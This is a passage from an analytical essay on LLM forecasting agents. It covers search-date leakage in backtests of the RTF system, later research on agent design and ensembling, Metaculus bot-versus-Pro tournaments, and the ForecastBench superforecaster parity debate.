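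El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) audited Google's date filter on 393 resolved Metaculus questions to find out how common this is. Their paper, *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, names RTF among the systems that rely on date filtering. For each question, they ran 10 to 20 searches, with the day the question opened as the cutoff, and collected about 100 pages. A language model then graded each page for information from after the cutoff. The model agreed with human graders on 76% of a sample of 134 pages, and most disagreements were between neighboring grades.

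A third of the pages contained information from after the cutoff. For 71% of the questions, at least one page had a major leak, and for 41%, at least one page gave the answer. In one case, the filter returned an article from 2016 for a question about North Korean missile tests, but a list of related stories beside the article mentioned a launch in December 2023, which gave the answer.

El Lahib and colleagues then measured how such pages affect a Brier score. They used 93 questions from 2025 for which at least one page gave the answer. With only leak-free pages, their model scored 0.242, about the same as the 0.244 it scored with no pages at all. With only the pages that had major leaks, it scored 0.108. They deliberately chose worst cases, so the effect would be smaller on an ordinary set of questions.

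Several differences suggest that RTF was less affected. The agents in the published trace read only search snippets, which would usually leave out a sidebar, though a snippet from an updated page could still reveal the answer. The trace shows two searches, compared with at least ten per question in the audit. Pages also had less time to change. In the audit, the share of pages with later information fell from 46% for cutoffs in 2021 to 27% for cutoffs in 2025. The audit had no questions from 2024, and Hsieh and colleagues posted the paper only four months after their cutoff. But their questions resolved in the weeks just after the cutoff, so even a slightly late article could contain an answer.

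RTF's whole lead over the crowd could come from leaked answers to just four of the 201 questions. The lead is 0.6 in total squared error, and an average question contributes about 0.17. If the agents found the answer to a question and gave near-certain forecasts, they would eliminate nearly all of that question's error.

RTF's improvement on plain GPT-4o is harder to attribute to leaks. The total difference between a single RTF run and GPT-4o is about 6. If leaks were the only benefit of searching, they would have had to reveal about 29 answers, or one in seven. The audit found answers for a larger share of questions than that, but it involved far more reading. Legitimate news seems more likely to account for much of the improvement, because GPT-4o's knowledge was six months old and many of the questions depended on events of the previous few weeks. Determining which explanation is right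 would require the unpublished search logs.

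## What later systems and live tournaments show about RTF's design

Nobody else can repeat RTF's test without its code, questions and search logs. But other groups have since studied systems that share its main design choices: the model chooses its own searches, agents divide the work, and the final answer combines a few forecasts. None of them tested RTF itself, and most used newer models.

### Letting the model choose its searches

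*The Power of Simplicity in LLM-Based Event Forecasting* (Zhang, Abbood and colleagues, 2025) compared ReAct agents with a simpler program that retrieves data once and then asks the model for an answer. The task was to predict what kinds of events would occur between two countries on a given date, such as one making a pessimistic statement about the other. Forecasts were graded by F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and rewards naming the right kinds of event and leaving out the wrong ones. On broad categories, GPT-4o-mini, a smaller version of RTF's model, scored 38.5 as a ReAct agent. With a single retrieval that included records of past events, it scored between 40.0 and 43.8 at about a tenth of the cost. When the single retrieval included only news headlines, it scored 14.1.

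The agent's written thoughts seem to have been part of the problem. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini everything an agent had retrieved and asked for an answer in one step. On finer categories, it scored 30.8 with the data alone and 27.3 with the agent's thoughts included. They conclude that larger models benefit from such thoughts. But even their largest model, Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, scored higher on the broad categories when given only the data (45.8) than when run as a ReAct agent (41.8).

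This counts against ReAct's format more than against agent-led search. A single retrieval worked because Zhang and colleagues already knew which records would help, and every question needed the same kind of record. No single source chosen in advance could cover questions about both the price of ether and the TikTok bill.

FutureSearch, the company that criticized RTF's ether trace, ran a test in 2026 that is closer to RTF's task. Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, in *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, used 1,417 yes-or-no questions from October 2025 that resolved by the end of that year. The agents could search only a frozen collection of about 10,000 web pages per question, which avoids the leaks in Google's date filter. Each model forecast once as a ReAct agent and once from ready-made research summaries, with no searching of its own. These are the Brier scores:

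| Model | ReAct agent | Ready-made research |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 0.131 | 0.153 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.143 | 0.141 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.151 | 0.156 |
| Grok 4.20 Beta | 0.165 | 0.163 |

Liptay and colleagues write that the agents did significantly worse with ready-made research, but the difference was large only for Opus. Agent-led search seems to help if the model is good at searching, and it's hard to tell from these results whether GPT-4o was. These agents typically made 10 to 20 tool calls and read 5 to 20 pages in full, whereas in its published trace RTF made two searches about ether and opened no pages.

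The same study gives some evidence on forecasting advice like RTF's four principles. A prompt with forecasting tips made no difference to the Opus agent, which scored 0.131 with or without it. The same prompt improved Gemini's score from 0.141 to 0.129, the best result for any single model, when Gemini worked from ready-made research.

An agent with better search can still reason badly. Human experts reviewed 130 of the Opus agent's worst forecasts and found serious reasoning errors in 24. In one, the agent gave a 72% chance that a Nigerian university union would strike for at least a week, mostly because the union's president had promised a "total" strike. The agent had read that the union would meet again before deciding, but left this out of its final analysis. No such strike took place. Another recurring error was relying on a base rate after something had disrupted the process behind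 it. RTF's advice to assume that recent trends will continue could easily encourage this error.

Live tournament results suggest that elaborate agents had little advantage over simple ones when RTF appeared. Metaculus runs tournaments for forecasting bots and enters its own simple bots, which generally do one round of internet research, run a prompt of about 30 lines five times and combine the answers. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, the one using GPT-4o, which RTF also used, came fourth among the bots in the third quarter of 2024. Versions with newer models came first in early 2025 and second of 96 that spring. By Spring 2026 the best simple bot had fallen to 18th of 173, and Metaculus thinks models have become much better at using complex forecasting programs.

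### Dividing the work

The forecasting company Cassi divides the work into fixed stages, more like Halawi's pipeline than RTF's planner and assistants. According to *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, the system first generates sub-questions and search queries, then retrieves current articles and filters them for relevance and recency. Several models then forecast the question, and another model reads their reasoning and gives the final probability.

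In January 2026 Cassi and a system from xAI tied for second place on ForecastBench, an ongoing test run by the nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute. Superforecasters, people selected for strong forecasting records, came first. The xAI system was much closer to RTF than Cassi was. Its developers gave Grok the question, web search and Python, generated eight forecasts and averaged them. They described no separate planner or assistants like RTF's. Those two levels worked around GPT-4o's limits, and a later model may not need them.

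The tie doesn't show which design is better, because the two systems used different models, but Cassi's last stage suggests an improvement to RTF. If three agents answer 30%, 35% and 55%, taking the mean or median discards the reason for the 55%, while a model that reads all three explanations can check whether that agent found an important article. Flahavan, in *AI Forecasting is Quietly Reaching Human Expert Level*, describes a similar arrangement at the investment firm Bridgewater, where a supervisor agent reconciles disagreements between forecasters.

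### How many forecasts to combine

Liptay and colleagues also averaged four forecasts, two from Opus and one each from Gemini and GPT-5.4. On the 1,367 questions that all three models answered, the average scored 0.125, better than Opus alone at 0.130.

Metaculus tested larger groups in Spring 2026 by ranking the bots on one set of questions and comparing teams of the best ones with professional forecasters on another. A score of 0 means matching the professionals. The top bot alone scored −4.51, and teams of two to ten scored around −2. Larger teams did worse, until performance leveled off at about 50 bots. In the following season, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*).

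A bigger team did worse because each added bot ranked lower than the ones before it. That wouldn't happen with RTF, whose three forecasts come from identical agents. If separate runs on a question have mean μ and variance σ², the expected squared error of the average of *n* runs is

$$(\mu-o)^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

RTF's runs had a standard deviation of 0.092, so σ² is about 0.0085. Three runs was a sensible place to stop, because even an unlimited number would have improved on three by only σ²/3, or about 0.003. Newer agents vary from run to run by a similar amount. Liptay and colleagues ran Opus eight times on each of 200 difficult questions and found an average standard deviation of 0.08.

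After the Spring tournament, Metaculus asked bot builders how their bots worked and compared 33 features with the performance of 42 bots. No correlation was statistically significant after correction for the number of features, so the results are only suggestive. Using GPT-5.4 for the final forecast had the strongest correlation with performance (0.42), followed by checking similar questions or markets (0.34) and scraping web pages (0.33). The correlation was weaker for researching sub-questions (0.24) and almost zero for explicitly estimating base rates (0.02). Bots that combined several forecasts did slightly worse (−0.19), but given the results for teams, this probably reflects other differences between the bots.

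Other evidence also suggests that the model is important. When Liptay and colleagues replaced Gemini 3.0 Pro with 3.1 and kept the same research and prompt, the Brier score improved from 0.138 to 0.129. Hsieh and colleagues avoided fine-tuning partly so they could replace the model in this way.

### Live contests with professional forecasters

Metaculus's tournaments use questions about events that haven't happened yet, so no search can return the answer. In Spring 2026, ten Pro forecasters, whom Metaculus selects for their records on the site, answered 99 questions that the bots also received. The Pros had three days per question and could discuss it with each other. The bots forecast in the last 90 minutes and couldn't see the Pros' answers. Metaculus combined the ten Pros into one team and the ten best bots, chosen by their performance on other questions, into another.

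If the bot team gave probability *b* to what actually happened and the Pro team gave it *p*, the head-to-head score for that question is

$$100\,\ln\frac{b}{p}$$

If the Pros give an event a 75% chance, the bots give it 60%, and it happens, the bots score 100 × ln(0.60/0.75), or about −22. The logarithm makes confident mistakes lower the score sharply. If the bots give 1% to something that happens and the Pros give it 10%, the bots score about −230, which lowers an average over 99 questions by 2.3 points.

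The last column of the table converts each average back into a ratio, which is roughly the probability the bots gave to the actual outcomes divided by the probability the Pros gave.

| Season | Bot team's score | 95% interval | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 0.89 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 | 0.91 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 0.84 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | 0.82 |
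| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 0.99 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 | 1.00 |

Hsieh and colleagues posted their paper in the third quarter of 2024, when even the ten best bots combined were behind the Pros. "Human-level" would therefore have been wrong at the time if it meant the level of the best human forecasters. A tie with Manifold is consistent with this, since a team of Pros is a much harder opponent.

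The bots then caught up, mostly between Q2 2025 and Spring 2026. Wilson gives a p-value of 0.935 for the Summer gap, so the data provide no evidence that either team was better, but they don't show that the teams were equal. The Summer interval in the table is a rough calculation from that p-value, and it includes a lead of about six points for either team.

RTF answers only yes-or-no questions. The Spring gap was a little wider on the 63 questions of that type, at −2.51, but the bots were ahead by 3.47 on questions that ask for a number. Individual Pros took nine of the top ten places in Spring and six in Summer, including the first four.

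Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, where they compete with hundreds of the site's users. Booth (2025) reported in *British AI beats human experts in contest to predict future* that ManticAI came eighth in the Summer 2025 Cup. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with the forecasting company Preseen, wrote that a bot was in first place and five were in the top ten on August 20, 2026.

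A bot's rank among all entrants can overstate its skill, because many people answer only a few questions. *AI Forecasting in 2026* reports that one of Metaculus' simple bots came 33rd of 1,130 entrants in the Spring 2026 Cup, but also 33rd of the 54 who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions.

### ForecastBench and its human baseline

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The p-values were 0.41 for Cassi, about 0.15 for two xAI entries and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. In January Bastani and colleagues had extrapolated that parity would come in November.

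Good Judgment, which sells forecasts by superforecasters, objected a week later in *Not So Fast*. The human forecasts date from July 2024, and the superforecasters made them largely alone, with little updating. They normally work in teams and revise their forecasts as news comes in, so Good Judgment argues the benchmark understates what they can do. The Forecasting Research Institute had listed the age of the forecasts among its own caveats. Because the people and models answered different questions, it has to adjust statistically for difficulty to compare them, and it says this comparison grows less reliable over time. It planned a new superforecaster round for fall 2026.

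A new round would give the benchmark a current baseline, but it would not address Good Judgment's other objection if the superforecasters again work alone. Good Judgment also cited the Pros' large lead in Metaculus's tournaments, but most of that lead was gone in the 2026 results.

The use of market prices is also disputed. Half of ForecastBench's questions come from sites such as Manifold and Polymarket, and entrants can see the market's price from ten days before their forecasts are due, as the superforecasters could. Cassi produces its own forecast first and then compares it with the market price. If the two differ a lot, a model can then revise the forecast. This step improved Cassi's Brier score by nearly 0.01.

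*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous forum analysis, measured how much the market price helps models forecast. On a scale where always answering 50% scores 50, the benchmark's own models typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 when given it. Copying the price would have scored 70.9. Of 527 entries, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market price on the due date, and none was demonstrably more accurate after correction for the number of entries. Cassi and the superforecasters came closest to beating it.

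This makes RTF's result look more surprising. Most of these entries are newer than RTF and had an older market price to start from, yet they did worse than the market. RTF matched Manifold, apparently without seeing any price. The 201 Manifold markets may have been easier to beat than ForecastBench's mix, and leaked answers or luck may also have helped RTF.

### What people want from AI forecasters

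One obvious use of AI forecasters is trading. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026), the founder of a forecasting startup says its AI turned $35 into $2 million on the betting site Kalshi in seven months. AI forecasters can also answer questions that are too specific for a prediction market. Hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks (Alexander, 2026, *The AI Forecasting Agenda*). Alexander considers AI forecasters equal to or better than top humans on ordinary questions, citing ForecastBench and a September 2026 report in The Economist on the Metaculus Cup.

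Both human and machine forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. In the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year, and it did.

Governments and companies would often rather know what would happen *if* they did something, such as how a vaccine mandate would affect deaths. About a year before Alexander's November article, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander consulted thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions.

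Even an accurate conditional forecast may not show what causes what. The economy might be more likely to do badly in the year after the Democrats win an election, but a weak economy may have helped them win. Nobody can rerun the election, so the institute is testing AI forecasters on Freeciv, a computer strategy game in which researchers can return to a saved point, change one decision and see what happens.
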